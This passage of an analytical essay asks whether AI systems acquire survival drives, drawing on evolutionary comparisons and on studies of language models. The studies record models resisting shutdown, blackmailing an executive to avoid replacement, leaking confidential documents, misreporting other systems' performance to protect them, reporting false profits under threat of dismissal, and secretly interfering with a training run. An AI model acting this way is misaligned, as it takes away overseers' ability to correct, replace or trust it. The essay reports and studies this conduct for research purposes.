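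LeCun also observed that the robot's interest in self-preservation ends once it has delivered the coffee. This is true, and it is characteristic of an instrumental goal. But a robot whose goal is to play as much chess as possible never finishes, so its interest in self-preservation doesn't end. LeCun also claimed that instrumental goals are much weaker than hardwired ones. This is not true in general, because in the formula the robot's reason to avoid shutdown grows in proportion to V, without limit.

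It is less clear how many goals give an agent this reason to survive. *Instrumental Convergence?* considers an imaginary agent, Sia, with randomly chosen desires. It concludes that we should not think Sia more likely than not to make choices that promote her own survival, although she will be biased towards keeping her present desires and leaving less to chance. However, developers do not choose goals at random. They want systems that carry out long projects, which usually need someone or something to keep working on them.

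The system that pursues the goal later need not be the same one. Bostrom noted that software can copy itself, so an agent may care little about preserving one copy as long as another pursues the same goal. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell raises a broader doubt in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), where she points out that a person asked for a cup of coffee does not start gathering the world's resources and preventing interference. But people also care about their friends, the law and a quiet life, which together act as a large L. The premise is therefore sound for agents that plan, have a goal that needs their own later work, and care little about the harm they do in protecting it.

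### Whether training contains anything like death

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, a stage called pretraining. Its predictions cannot end the training run, so pretraining does not reward behaviour that keeps the model running. Developers then train the model on examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning to train it on tasks it attempts.

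Each attempt is called an episode, and staying on can matter within it. If l(t) is the chance that the system is still running at step t and r(t) is the reward it would collect there, its expected reward is

Σ l(t)r(t),

which has the same form as the life-table sum R0. Suppose a system earns a reward of 1 for finishing a programming job of ten steps, and a careless step has a 5% chance of crashing the computer it is using. A careless system finishes 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). One that cuts the risk to 1% a step finishes 90% of the time, so training will favour its behaviour.

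By contrast, a model that answers a mathematics question in a single response cannot affect whether it will still be running when the reward is given. l(t) is therefore the same however the model behaves, and training cannot select for behaviour that keeps it running. The second premise therefore holds for only some kinds of training.

A crash also differs from death in that the network remains afterward. A gazelle cannot learn from dying, which is one reason evolution had to supply the fear in advance. After a crash, the training procedure adjusts the network so that the next attempt goes better. Over thousands of crashes, the network can learn which actions cause them and when they matter, so it has less need of an inborn fear.

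Most episodes end because the system has finished, and training often rewards stopping at the right moment, such as when an assistant has answered the question. Training favours preventing a shutdown if being shut down halfway through a task means losing the reward. But developers can make shutdown part of the task and give the full reward for complying, so that training favours compliance.

Training may also teach systems to resist shutdown without teaching them anything about survival. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) reports that researchers at Palisade Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, suspect that reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming causes this resistance. This training mostly rewards correct final answers, so models may learn to get round obstacles, including some of their instructions. Chin adds that developers want some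 of this persistence, because an agent that gives up at the first setback is no use for a long project.

A system with a general habit of removing obstacles might remove a shutdown command just as it would remove a broken link. For safety purposes, this habit would count as a survival drive, since its usual effect would be to keep the system running. It would resemble the gazelle's narrow alarms more than a person's wish to live. Unlike that wish, it would probably disappear when the task was done, because no obstacles would remain.

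### Reasoning or a stand-in

Animals have built-in likings because they lack information, and in Samuelson and Swinkels's model a fully informed agent doesn't need such likings. A language model trained on text about servers, off switches and project deadlines can work out when it needs to stay on. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told Quanta Magazine that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to create subgoals will realise it has to survive to achieve the goals it was given. If he is right, such an agent doesn't need a built-in liking for survival.

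This puts the first and third premises in tension. A system that reasons better will more reliably notice that staying on is useful, so it will gain less from a built-in urge to stay on. People who worry about very capable systems therefore have a stronger case that these systems would seek survival as a means to other goals than that they would have a survival drive like an animal's.

A stand-in could still appear for several reasons. One is that reasoning takes time, and training may favour a shortcut that is nearly as good. Suppose staying on is the right choice in 99% of episodes, and thinking it through every time uses up 2% of the available reward. A system that always stays on earns up to 99% of the reward, while one that always reasons correctly earns 98%. If staying on is wrong in 10% of episodes, the first system earns at most 90%, and the second does better. A stand-in does better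 only when the share of episodes in which it is wrong is smaller than the share of reward lost to reasoning.

A model also reasons poorly early in training. It could pick up a simple preference then and keep it after learning to reason, as some maze-running agents kept their preference for an earlier goal through a second round of training. Even a capable model may know a lot about the world but little about its own situation, such as whether its replacement would do a better job. By the information argument, a built-in preference would then be useful, but it would not have to be a preference for staying in operation. If the developers know more about the replacement than the model does, the useful preference is to defer to them.

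The information argument also concerns only what training would favour. A mild preference for staying switched on that never reduced the system's reward could arise by accident, and nothing in training would remove it. The third premise could therefore be true, but the reason it is so plausible for animals weakens as models improve.

### How far the comparison with evolution goes

The AI researcher Quintin Pope has been one of the main critics of arguing from evolution to AI. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) mainly disputed a prediction about abilities. Some writers expected AI systems to make a sudden leap in ability during training because humans had made one after evolving. But Pope's objections to other uses of the comparison are also relevant to drives.

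People's taste for ice cream is a standard example of a desire that evolution failed to control. In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Pope answers that ice cream didn't exist in the ancestral environment, so there could be no selection against liking it. Developers, however, can penalise a model for behaviour they don't want, and this matters for survival drives. There was no selection pressure to remove the wish to live from animals that had finished breeding, but developers can write thousands of episodes in which the work is finished and reward the system for letting someone switch it off.

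Pope also points out that evolution worked through the genome, which shapes how an animal learns, and that most of what the animal learns is lost when it dies. Gradient descent, the usual method of training a neural network, adjusts the numbers inside the network that produce its behaviour. This is more like an animal's learning than like the evolution of its species, so the keys an agent collects in a maze are better evidence about gradient descent than the hedgehog's reflex is.

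*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* argues that Pope goes too far, because explaining one development in human history does not make evolution useless as evidence about everything else. If we threw out every comparison whose mechanism we understood and that did not carry over directly, we would have few comparisons left.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend a broader use of the comparison in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). As Robin Hanson paraphrases them in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, you can infer little about what a mind will want in other circumstances from knowing that natural selection or training produced it. For example, nobody could easily have predicted that people would enjoy sucralose or sex with contraception. Developers can penalise a want only if it shows up during training, and a powerful system may later have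 options it didn't have in training.

This gives us good reason to doubt that penalties will catch everything, but little reason to expect a survival drive in particular. If we can predict so little from training about what a system will want, we have no special grounds for thinking it will want to survive. A system with some other strange goal might still resist shutdown, but like the chess robot, it would do so because it couldn't achieve its goal once shut down.

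Pope's objections also affect the fourth premise, that a stand-in would persist. In the mazes with useless keys, the agent's habit persisted because training had ended. A developer who notices such a habit can resume training. Later training can also remove a trait unintentionally. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (de la Fuente and Conmy, 2026) examines a model that other researchers had trained to answer in the light of a philosophy of impermanence, which reduced self-interested misbehaviour in tests. The paper reports that further training on harmless, unrelated examples could erase this effect while leaving the model's abilities intact.

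The trait the researchers erased was roughly the opposite of a survival drive, so the finding is only indirect evidence that a survival drive would fade. It also means that a system trained to accept shutdown may later stop accepting it. How long either trait lasts seems to depend on the details of training, since the one they tested survived better when they had mixed some of the model's own ordinary answers into the original training.

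### Learning survival from human writing

A language model could acquire something like a survival drive even if its survival was never useful. People often write about wanting to live, and much fiction is about machines that want to live too. Boudry (2026), in *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don’t)*, recalls the scene in *2001: A Space Odyssey* in which the computer HAL pleads and bargains as an astronaut disconnects it. A model that has learned to predict such stories might behave like HAL when someone casts it as an AI facing shutdown.

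Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether text about AI has effects of this kind. They pretrained four language models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, and varied only the text about AI. They trained one model on ordinary web text and another on similar text with most discussion of AI filtered out, including references to evil AI characters such as HAL. They trained the other two on ordinary text with about 1% artificial documents added, which showed AI systems behaving badly in risky situations for one model and well for the other.

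The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions. Each described a situation and offered an AI assistant two actions, one of which was misaligned, meaning it went against what the developers or users would want. The misaligned action usually had practical appeal, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. The researchers had written artificial documents about situations like those in the questions drawn from articles, but not for the questions drawn from textbooks.

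| Text about AI in pretraining | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The text about AI that a model is trained on clearly affects its predictions of what an AI assistant will do. Stories about good behaviour had by far the largest effect, which carried over to situations that the added documents did not cover. Stories about bad behaviour had a small effect that did not carry over. Guessing would produce 50%, so the first model's 45% does not show that ordinary text gave it a preference for misaligned actions.

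Some of these differences remained after all four models had the same further training as assistants. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose misaligned actions 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Even the model trained on extra stories about bad behaviour ended up less misaligned than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that further training may correct a bad tendency more easily if the model learned it clearly early in training.

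The questions cover deception, flattery, power-seeking and many other topics, so the totals do not measure a survival drive. The filter also left in people's writing about their own fear of death. If models learn to value survival from human writing in general, this experiment would have missed most of the effect.

De la Fuente and Conmy trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, directly on answers that treated its continued operation as worth preserving. In some answers, the model gave its own reasons for continuing, such as the context it had built up and its unfinished work. When asked whether it was alive, for example, it said it was not biologically alive and then explained why its continued operation mattered. In another version, the answers still recommended keeping the system on, but only for ordinary practical reasons.

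They then put the models through 36 conversations about shutdown, replacement and similar events, and another model scored each conversation from 1 to 10 for self-preservation. The model that had learned the most explicit personal reasons scored highest. In one conversation, it was a university help-desk assistant during a change of accounts. The user kept asking for a short note about an incident, and the model kept recommending that the university leave the assistant available. The conversation scored 8, although the model neither refused the request nor deceived anyone.

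The experiment shows that developers can easily teach a model to argue for its own survival, and that stating reasons helps the behaviour spread to new situations. It doesn't show whether ordinary training does this by accident. The behaviour is also unusual for a survival drive because the model learned reasons as part of it, whereas an animal's fear works without reasons. Researchers could test whether the behaviour depends on those reasons by offering the model a replacement that already has all the context and will finish the work.

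Imitation can also improve a model's behavior. Chin reports that Anthropic trained Claude on principles of AI safety and fictional stories about well-behaved AI, and that Claude's rate of blackmail in one test fell from 65% to 19%.

### A bias that comes with better answers

Developers commonly train AI assistants the way the Atari agents were trained, with rewards learned from people's choices. People pick the best of several answers without explaining why, and a second program, the reward model, learns to predict their choices and then supplies the reward.

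*Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) shows how this can strengthen a trait that nobody chose. The researchers first trained a model to give two kinds of answer to certain questions. The good answers contained the word "AI", whether or not it was relevant, and the poor ones did not. Another language model, standing in for human judges, preferred the good answers for their quality. In the pairs the researchers used for training, the keyword often appeared only in the chosen answer and hardly ever only in the rejected one. The reward model therefore learned to favour the keyword as well as the quality.

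Before reinforcement learning, 19% of the model's answers contained the keyword, and afterward nearly all of them did. The researchers also left the model unchanged and had the reward model pick the best of 16 answers, which raised the rate from 20% to 60%. When they made the good answers only slightly better than the others, this selection still raised the rate from 11% to 33%. When quality and the keyword were unrelated, the rate did not rise.

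They repeated the test with nine other traits, including a concern with self-preservation. Picking the best of several answers made all nine more common. They used no other method to test self-preservation, so they showed that selection favours answers expressing this concern, but not that further training would make the model itself produce more of them.

Talk of self-preservation spread here because it happened to accompany helpful answers, much as a neutral gene can spread when it lies next to a useful one, whereas the gazelle's fear spread because it was useful. This route doesn't depend on the first two premises, since continued operation does not have to help the model. It does depend on a link between helpful answers and talk of self-preservation, which Hahm and colleagues created on purpose. They leave open whether ordinary training ever creates such a link.

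### Making survival the goal

A designer could also reward survival directly, and Dennett's sleeper has a reason to. The sleeper wants the robot to protect the capsule, but checking that the robot is working may be easier than checking that the person inside is healthy. If the sleeper trains the robot by rewarding it for every year it keeps running, the robot will learn to keep running whether or not there is still anyone to protect. The first premise explains why the sleeper might choose this reward, but the robot does not need a stand-in for a further goal, because it learned to pursue survival itself.

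A more careful sleeper would reward the robot only while the person inside was alive, and would include landslides in its training. The sleeper could then expect the robot to sacrifice itself when necessary, at least in situations like those it had trained on. Evolution sometimes produces a similar result, as when parents die defending their young.

Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist also interviewed by Quanta Magazine, thinks a machine would need more than a reward to care about surviving. It would need something like a body, with parts that depend on one another and fail unless the machine maintains them. Di Paolo imagines a robot that loses its skills unless it uses them but overheats when it does. Such a robot might ask to postpone a job until tomorrow, and would care more about existing than about finishing the job. On this view, survival has to be a core goal, not a subgoal, and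 present language models are not organised in the right way because what they say has no effect on whether their parts keep working.

Di Paolo may be right about caring, but a system does not have to care about itself to resist shutdown, as Russell's coffee robot shows. Nobody seems to have trained a language model with its own survival as the explicit objective. The closest experiments are evolutionary simulations like Kanagawa and Doya's. Companies have little reason to try it with their products, because a system that valued its own survival might refuse risky tasks. Di Paolo used to raise this problem with students by asking whether they really wanted an autonomous robot, since it would probably refuse to go to Mars.

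### Competition among systems

LeCun and Zador assume that natural selection does not act on AI systems. *The Selfish Machine*, an essay on AI and evolution, questions this assumption. Selection requires only that systems differ, that new systems inherit some of these differences, and that some kinds leave more copies than others. Developers already build new models partly from the data and methods used for old ones, and they drop the models that do badly. If systems that made themselves hard to replace stayed in use longer and influenced more of their successors, this trait could become more common even if no training run rewarded it.

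The systems would not need to want anything for this to happen. Wheat has no desires, yet it covers much of the world's farmland because people find it useful. Selection by people can also work against self-protection, since farmers have mostly bred from animals that were easy to handle. A company choosing between two equally capable models would likewise normally prefer the one that did not resist being turned off by its staff.

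The comparison with farm animals holds only if people do the choosing and can see what they are choosing. Customers might keep paying for an assistant that had persuaded them they could not manage without it. The risk would be greater if systems could copy themselves and pay for their own computers, because those that avoided shutdown would leave more copies whether or not anyone found them useful. Selection would then act on them much as it acted on gazelles.

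## What tests of current language models show

Since 2025, several groups of researchers have put language models in simulated situations where someone is about to shut them down or replace them. Many of the models resisted, and a few did so in nearly every trial. A survival drive would explain this, but so would a strong tendency to finish tasks, confusion about conflicting instructions, or imitation of fictional machines that plead for their lives. As with animal drives, it helps to test whether a model still resists when staying on has no further use, and whether it stops resisting when offered a competing gain or a good substitute for staying on.

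### Shutdown in the middle of a task

Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, report more than 100,000 trials that Palisade Research ran on thirteen models. Each model worked through a list of maths problems, asking for them one at a time. Partway through, it learned that asking for the next problem would shut it down. The researchers counted it as resistance if the model interfered with the shutdown and went on to answer more problems.

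Thorstad (2026) reports in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time when researchers gave no instruction about it. Thorstad does not find this surprising, because the researchers had asked for answers and given the models no reason to think that shutdown would do anything except interrupt the work. A request in the user's message to allow shutdown cut the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was 67% when the request explicitly applied even if the task was unfinished, and 2% when the request took priority over every other instruction.

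The position of the instruction also mattered. A company that deploys a model can put instructions in a system prompt, and OpenAI trains its models to give these more weight than a user's messages. Yet the models in Palisade's study were consistently less likely to allow shutdown when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt. The highest rate of interference for any model explicitly told not to interfere was 97%. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that stricter wording raised Grok 4's rate from 93% to 97%, which seems to contradict Thorstad's 2%. Thorstad's figures are for instructions in the user's message, so the difference in placement might explain the gap.

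An earlier round of experiments came closer to testing a concern for survival. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025), in *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, warned some models that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again. Every model given this warning resisted shutdown substantially more often. The warning had no bearing on the maths problems, so a drive to finish them doesn't obviously explain the increase. However, the researchers doubt that the models believed the warning, and a model trained on human stories might treat it as a cue to play a character who is afraid to die.

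One reader of that post repeated the test but told the models they would earn points for solving problems until a shutdown notice arrived, and for shutting down after that. Three OpenAI models then resisted shutdown in at most 1 of 100 trials, and in at most 2 of 100 when the prompt included a line much like the "never run again" warning. The reader had tuned the prompt on two of these models, so the rates may be unusually low. Even so, this kind of warning had a large effect under the original instructions and hardly any under the new ones. If the models had a survival drive, clear instructions about what counted as success easily overrode it.

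### Obedience, persistence and survival

In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind suspected that the models were trying to reconcile two instructions, one to solve the problems and one to accept shutdown. They built a similar test for Gemini 2.5 Pro and ran 1,000 episodes of each version of the test. They used a stricter measure, counting any response as a failure to comply unless the model went straight ahead with the shutdown. For example, a model that looked around the computer before complying still failed.

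| What the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about a shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown notice might come, and it must comply | 84% |
| Complying took precedence over everything else, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and that a newer model would replace it after a wipe | 100% |
| To shut down, but only after it had submitted its answers | 100% |

Under each of the three versions that produced full compliance from Gemini, o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 of their episodes. Rajamanoharan and Nanda had expected that if the models had a strong survival drive, the threat of being wiped would bring it out.

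The version in which the work was already finished is especially useful as a test of a survival drive. But the model had also received an order to shut down, and it may have cared more about the order than about continuing. Suppose it gives weight V to finishing the task, w to its own continuation and c to complying. It resists when

V + w > c.

Once the task is done V is zero, so full compliance shows only that w is smaller than c, not that w is zero. The 7% in the original version doesn't help measure w either, because V alone could have exceeded c. The 1,000 episodes without a failure are also compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%. Rajamanoharan and Nanda accept that the models might have a mild preference for survival, which this test is too noisy to measure.

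Palisade's researchers had also tried clearer wording, and some models still resisted. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda ran Palisade's wording in their test, it worked less well than their own. They don't claim their wording would work everywhere. A prompt that produces or removes a behaviour in one setting is weak evidence about other settings.

The two groups still agree on much. In an update quoted by Live Science, Palisade's researchers wrote that neither survival behaviour nor ambiguous instructions could be the whole explanation. They thought the most likely cause was reinforcement learning that had taught some models to prioritize completing tasks over following instructions carefully. In the formula, this would mean that V is too large and w may be zero.

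Readers of Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post disputed whether the original instructions were ambiguous. One compared the test to a quiz in which the organiser tells you to let someone take your pen, and thought it would be odd to hide the pen. One of the researchers compared it to an escape room, where a voice that threatens to end the game sounds like part of the puzzle. Another reader thought the ambiguity didn't matter, because a model that resists shutdown to finish a quiz is reasoning like the coffee robot. If it can reach the same conclusion again in each new task, it may be dangerous without having any lasting drive. The reply was that this danger is easier to manage, since a sentence in the prompt could tell the model to put obedience first. Such a sentence might not override a drive that the model carried from one conversation to the next.

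Thorstad adds that Palisade studied one harmless task, and that most of the resistance that remained after the instructions were made clearer came from a single model. The study is good evidence that some models resist shutdown to finish small tasks, but it does not show that they would resist after finishing the task or when obedience clearly took priority.

### Choosing between an old system and its successor

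Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) asked models for advice instead of testing whether they would resist shutdown. For *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, they generated 1,000 scenarios in which a company might replace one AI system with another whose average test score was 0 to 5 percentage points higher. Each model considered every scenario twice, once as the system in use and once as its proposed replacement.

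A model could reasonably decide that a one-point lead did not justify the trouble of switching, but it should then decide the same in both roles. The researchers counted how often a model recommended keeping the old system when it had the old system's role but installing the new one when it had the new system's role. The lowest rate was 3.5% of scenarios, for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the highest was 77.7%, for a version of Grok 4 Fast. Of the 23 models, 13 had rates above 40%. The rates did not track general ability. GPT-5.1 had a rate of 20.3%, while its successor, GPT-5.2, scored higher on a difficult science test but had a rate of 61.3%.

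A model can contradict itself at a high rate without having a strong drive. Suppose the successor leads by Δ points and switching is worth the trouble only if the lead exceeds k. A neutral adviser recommends the successor when Δ > k. An adviser that favors itself by w points recommends being replaced only when Δ > k + w, but recommends itself as a replacement when Δ > k − w. It contradicts itself when the lead is between k − w and k + w. If k is 1.5 and w is 5, that range includes every scenario in the experiment, and the model's rate would be 100%. Yet the same model would recommend being replaced by a successor that was 10 points better.

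The results fit a small w better than an unconditional drive, because the contradictions became rarer as the lead grew. With small leads, models in the role of the old system often cited risks and switching costs that were not in the scenario, but they dismissed those costs in the role of the successor. Migliarini and colleagues also asked models to judge the two systems as outsiders. These verdicts usually matched the models' answers as the successor, so most of the distortion came from models defending the old system.

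More reasoning reduced the bias in the models where the researchers varied it. The rate for gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, was 69.8% on its lowest reasoning setting and 37.9% on its highest. Qwen3-8B went from 85.6% without reasoning to 41.6% with it. The researchers also added various sentences to the prompts of two versions of a larger Qwen model:

| Sentence added to the prompt | Without extended reasoning | With extended reasoning |
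|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 33.2% |
| A competitor will answer too | 81.4% | 38.9% |
| The new model is a fine-tuned version of the old one | 67.9% | 16.7% |
| The company's interests come before the model's own | 48.3% | 27.4% |
| The model should accept replacement | 32.1% | 3.2% |

Describing the successor as a continuation of the old model made replacement more acceptable, as one would expect if a model cared about something the successor could carry on. The effect on the reasoning version is uncertain because its rate without any added sentence varied by about 15 points between runs. The company's interests outweighed the bias in many scenarios, but the bias persisted when the scenario described the old system as a known security risk, with rates between 31% and 78% across the six models tested.

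These results all depend on a role that the prompt assigns. A model told it is the system in use may argue for that system the way a salesman argues for his employer's product. The outside judge helps check for random answers and ordinary caution, but it does not test this explanation. A better check would be to cast the model as a human consultant hired to defend the old system. If the contradictions were just as common in that role, they would have little to do with the model's own survival.

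The researchers also let models answer under their real names, using published test scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted replacement by Gemini 3 Pro 89% of the time, but by Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 27%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted nearly every challenger at least half the time, including some with lower scores than its own. Its low rate in the main experiment may therefore reflect too much deference rather than a fair weighing of the evidence.

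### A successor with the same goals

Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (2025) put 16 models in charge of a fictional company's email. Each model read that an executive planned to replace it that day and was having an affair. The scenario suggested that honest objections would fail, so blackmail seemed to be the only way to prevent the replacement.

In one version, the researchers told the model to promote American interests, while the company and the new system had aims that differed from the model's. In another, the researchers gave the model no goal, and the emails said that the new system had the same priorities and performed better. A model that acted only to further the company's work should have accepted this replacement. The table shows how often six of the models attempted blackmail in 100 trials of each version.

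| Model | Successor with different goals | Better successor with the same goals |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.6 | 87% | 63% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% |

GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 behaved like agents that wanted to protect a goal, since they had almost no objection to being replaced by a successor that shared it. Claude Opus 4 usually resisted even a successor with the same goal. This is probably the best evidence from language models that such a successor may not satisfy the model it replaces.

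A model may refuse a better replacement for reasons other than a desire to survive. Some models wrote in their reasoning that nobody could verify the claim about the successor's priorities. Others hardly considered the successor and argued that shutting down a useful system must be bad for the company. A few did write that self-preservation was critical. Anthropic suspects that the refusals came from a mixture of a desire to survive, bad reasoning and suspicion of the scenario. To separate these causes, researchers could let the model examine the successor's work before it decides.

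No model attempted blackmail when it had access to a damaging secret but faced neither replacement nor a conflict of goals. Other harmful behaviour occurred even without a threat to the model. When the researchers guaranteed that a model would keep its position but gave it a goal that conflicted with the company's, every model leaked confidential documents, at rates from 4% to 100%.

The researchers had repeatedly revised the scenarios to make two Claude models misbehave, so the rates are weak evidence of how often models would do this in ordinary use. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind later traced blackmail and similar behaviour in such tests largely to prompts that stressed how important the model's goal was. Without that language, the behaviour almost disappeared. This explanation fits GPT-4.1 well but Claude Opus 4 less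 well, since Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail 86% of the time when it was given no goal.

### Models that protect other models

Some models also resist the shutdown of other systems. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which eight models carried out routine work, such as grading another AI system's performance, that would lead to the other system's shutdown or deletion if done properly. The researchers did not ask the models to protect the other system and only let them find records of their past work with it.

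All eight models protected the other system in some trials, either by misreporting its performance or by interfering with its shutdown. Kahn reports that in 99.7% of trials of one kind, Gemini 3 Flash prevented the shutdown of a system it had worked well with. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually objected openly and refused the task. The models protected the other system less often when the records described it as uncooperative, but they still did so.

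Gemini 3 Pro also prevented its own shutdown more often when another system was present (31% of the time) than when it was alone (1%). Gemini 3 Flash wrote in its reasoning that the other system would lose its partner. If that reasoning reflects why the models prevented their shutdown, survival was an instrumental goal in those trials, as it is for a father who keeps off thin ice for his children's sake.

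Several explanations remain open. Fortune (2026) quotes the researchers' suggestion that the models may have a general aversion to harming other agents, or "something resembling AI solidarity". *Peer preservation in LLMs*, a replication with five of the models, tested these two explanations against each other. In one set of trials, a low grade would get a human employee dismissed instead of an AI system shut down. Across four models, there was no significant difference in how strongly they protected the employee and the AI system. This counts against a special loyalty to other AI systems and suggests that models extend to software a concern for people that they learned in training. If so, some resistance to their own shutdown might have the same source.

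The replication confirmed that models protect cooperative systems more, but it did not confirm the size of the difference. Its results for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original ones by over 20 percentage points. In one model family, larger models protected others less than smaller ones did, although not at every step up in size. More reasoning increased protection in some models and reduced it in others. The replication also tested a small open model, OLMo-3-7B, after each of three stages of training as an assistant. The combined rate of protective misbehaviour hardly changed across the stages (16.3, 17.5 and 15.1), but the model made fewer attempts to save a copy of the other system and more often behaved well only under observation. The tendency was therefore present by the end of the first stage, when the model first learned from example answers, and later training did not remove it.

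### Looking for the motive

Behaviour rarely shows whether a model wants to survive for its own sake. While a model has a task to do, wanting to finish it and wanting to survive are both reasons to stay on. Once the task is over, obedience can hide a weak wish to survive. Offering a replacement to finish the task can help separate the two motives, but only if the model believes the replacement is as good as the developers say. A model playing a character may also act as a creature with a survival drive would, in any test a writer could imagine. None of these studies explained to a model why training might have made it resist shutdown, so they don't show whether knowing this would weaken its resistance.

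Some researchers have tried to identify models' motives by asking for their hidden thoughts. In *Survive at All Costs*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models 1,000 dilemmas in which they could accept a likely shutdown or harm society to avoid it. The prompt asked each model for one choice to show users and another to keep to itself. GPT-5-Chat chose the harmful option in 0.9% of its public answers and 92.7% of its private ones, while Claude Opus 4.1 chose it in 1.5% and 2.9%. But asking for a concealed thought practically invites a model to write a character with something to conceal, so the private answers may be no closer to its real motives than the public ones.

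The same researchers had four models act as a company's financial manager and told them they would be dismissed after repeated losses. In two profitable years, every report was accurate. In the last of three loss-making years, three of the models each reported a false profit in four of five runs, and the fourth did so in two. This difference does not show that the threat caused the false reports, since a model might also hide a loss to please the company.

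Lu and colleagues then looked inside models for a pattern of activity associated with self-preservation. Models with a stronger pattern made more of the harmful choices, and strengthening or weakening the pattern changed how often a model made them. This is better evidence than a private answer because it links many choices to a common internal cause. But the pattern could still represent the idea of a character who values survival, which the model uses when it plays such a character.

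Christopher Altman tried to separate terminal from instrumental survival more directly. *Detecting Intrinsic and Instrumental Self-Preservation in Autonomous Agents* (2026) describes tests on simple agents of both kinds moving around a grid. Altman recorded each agent's path, including its actions and rewards, and fed these records to a second network called a Quantum Boltzmann Machine. Despite the name, it runs on ordinary computers. The network's hidden units fall into two halves, A and B, and the main measure is the entropy of one half:

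S = −Tr(ρ_A log ρ_A),

where ρ_A is a matrix that describes the possible states of half A and Tr adds up the entries on a matrix's diagonal. The entropy is zero when the half is in one definite state and grows as its state becomes more uncertain. Altman's hypothesis is that agents with survival as a terminal goal produce higher values, because that goal ties the two halves more tightly together.

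The method used this measure, three others and two filters against misleading patterns, and it classified every agent in the main experiment correctly. When Altman gave agents a mixture of the two goals, the entropy rose with the weight on continuing, with a correlation of 0.934 over 11 mixtures. The method is, in effect, an attempt to measure w.

These results call for caution because the method wrongly flagged 40% of one group of control agents, whose behaviour was unusually random. If 10 agents in 1,000 had survival as a terminal goal and the other 990 resembled those controls, the method would flag the 10 along with 396 others. Only about one flag in 40 would be correct. Altman also recommends at least 100 recorded paths for each type of agent but used 30.

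The explanation of the measure is also doubtful. Each term in the paper's formula for the network's energy involves only one hidden unit, so the two halves are independent once the input is fixed. The entropy of one half then measures how uncertain its own units are, rather than how strongly the two halves depend on each other.

The second network receives only the agent's recorded path, not its internals, so it would give two agents with identical paths the same score. Its success means that the agents on the grid behaved differently in some way the network could detect. This may be useful, but it does not provide a way to distinguish two agents that behave alike.

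Language models with known training would be a more relevant check on proposed measures of survival drives. De la Fuente and Conmy deliberately trained a model to treat its own continuation as worth preserving. If a measure could not distinguish that model from an otherwise similar one without this training, there would be little reason to trust it on a model whose motives were unknown.

### What developers tell models about shutdown

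Developers mostly describe how they want a model to behave when someone shuts it down, and say less about how it should feel. OpenAI has written that people need to be able to turn an agent off, a property it calls interruptibility. Anthropic trains Claude on a constitution of about 80 pages. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) quote passages from it that tell Claude not to deceive the people it works for or secretly sabotage their tasks. They note that Google has published nothing comparable for Gemini.

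According to Kahn, the constitution also tells Claude that Anthropic will try to preserve the weights of retired models, and will look for ways to do so even if the company closes. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained network, so a retired model could in principle run again. If a model has some wish to continue, this should make shutdown less threatening, much as the warning that it would "never run again" seems to have made it more threatening. But Kahn suggests that Claude might conclude that preventing a model's deletion is an important goal, though the constitution does not tell Claude to preserve itself or other AI systems.

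Companies publish some of their test results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. Anthropic first disclosed the blackmail in the card for Claude 4. According to Lynch and colleagues, Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, partly in later system cards. In their own experiments, Lynch and colleagues found that newer models misbehaved in other ways. In one simulation, Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to a training run because the run would remove a model's ability to say that it withdrew consent. Gemini interfered with the run in 19 of 20 trials and hid what it had done in 11 of them. It was resisting a change to a model, not a shutdown, so a low rate of blackmail does not rule out related behaviour that the original tests did not cover.

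A model's statements about shutdown are weak evidence, because developers train those statements too. Migliarini and colleagues designed their two-role test for this reason. They argue that a model can learn to deny any wish to survive without changing how it makes decisions.

### Models that suspect a test

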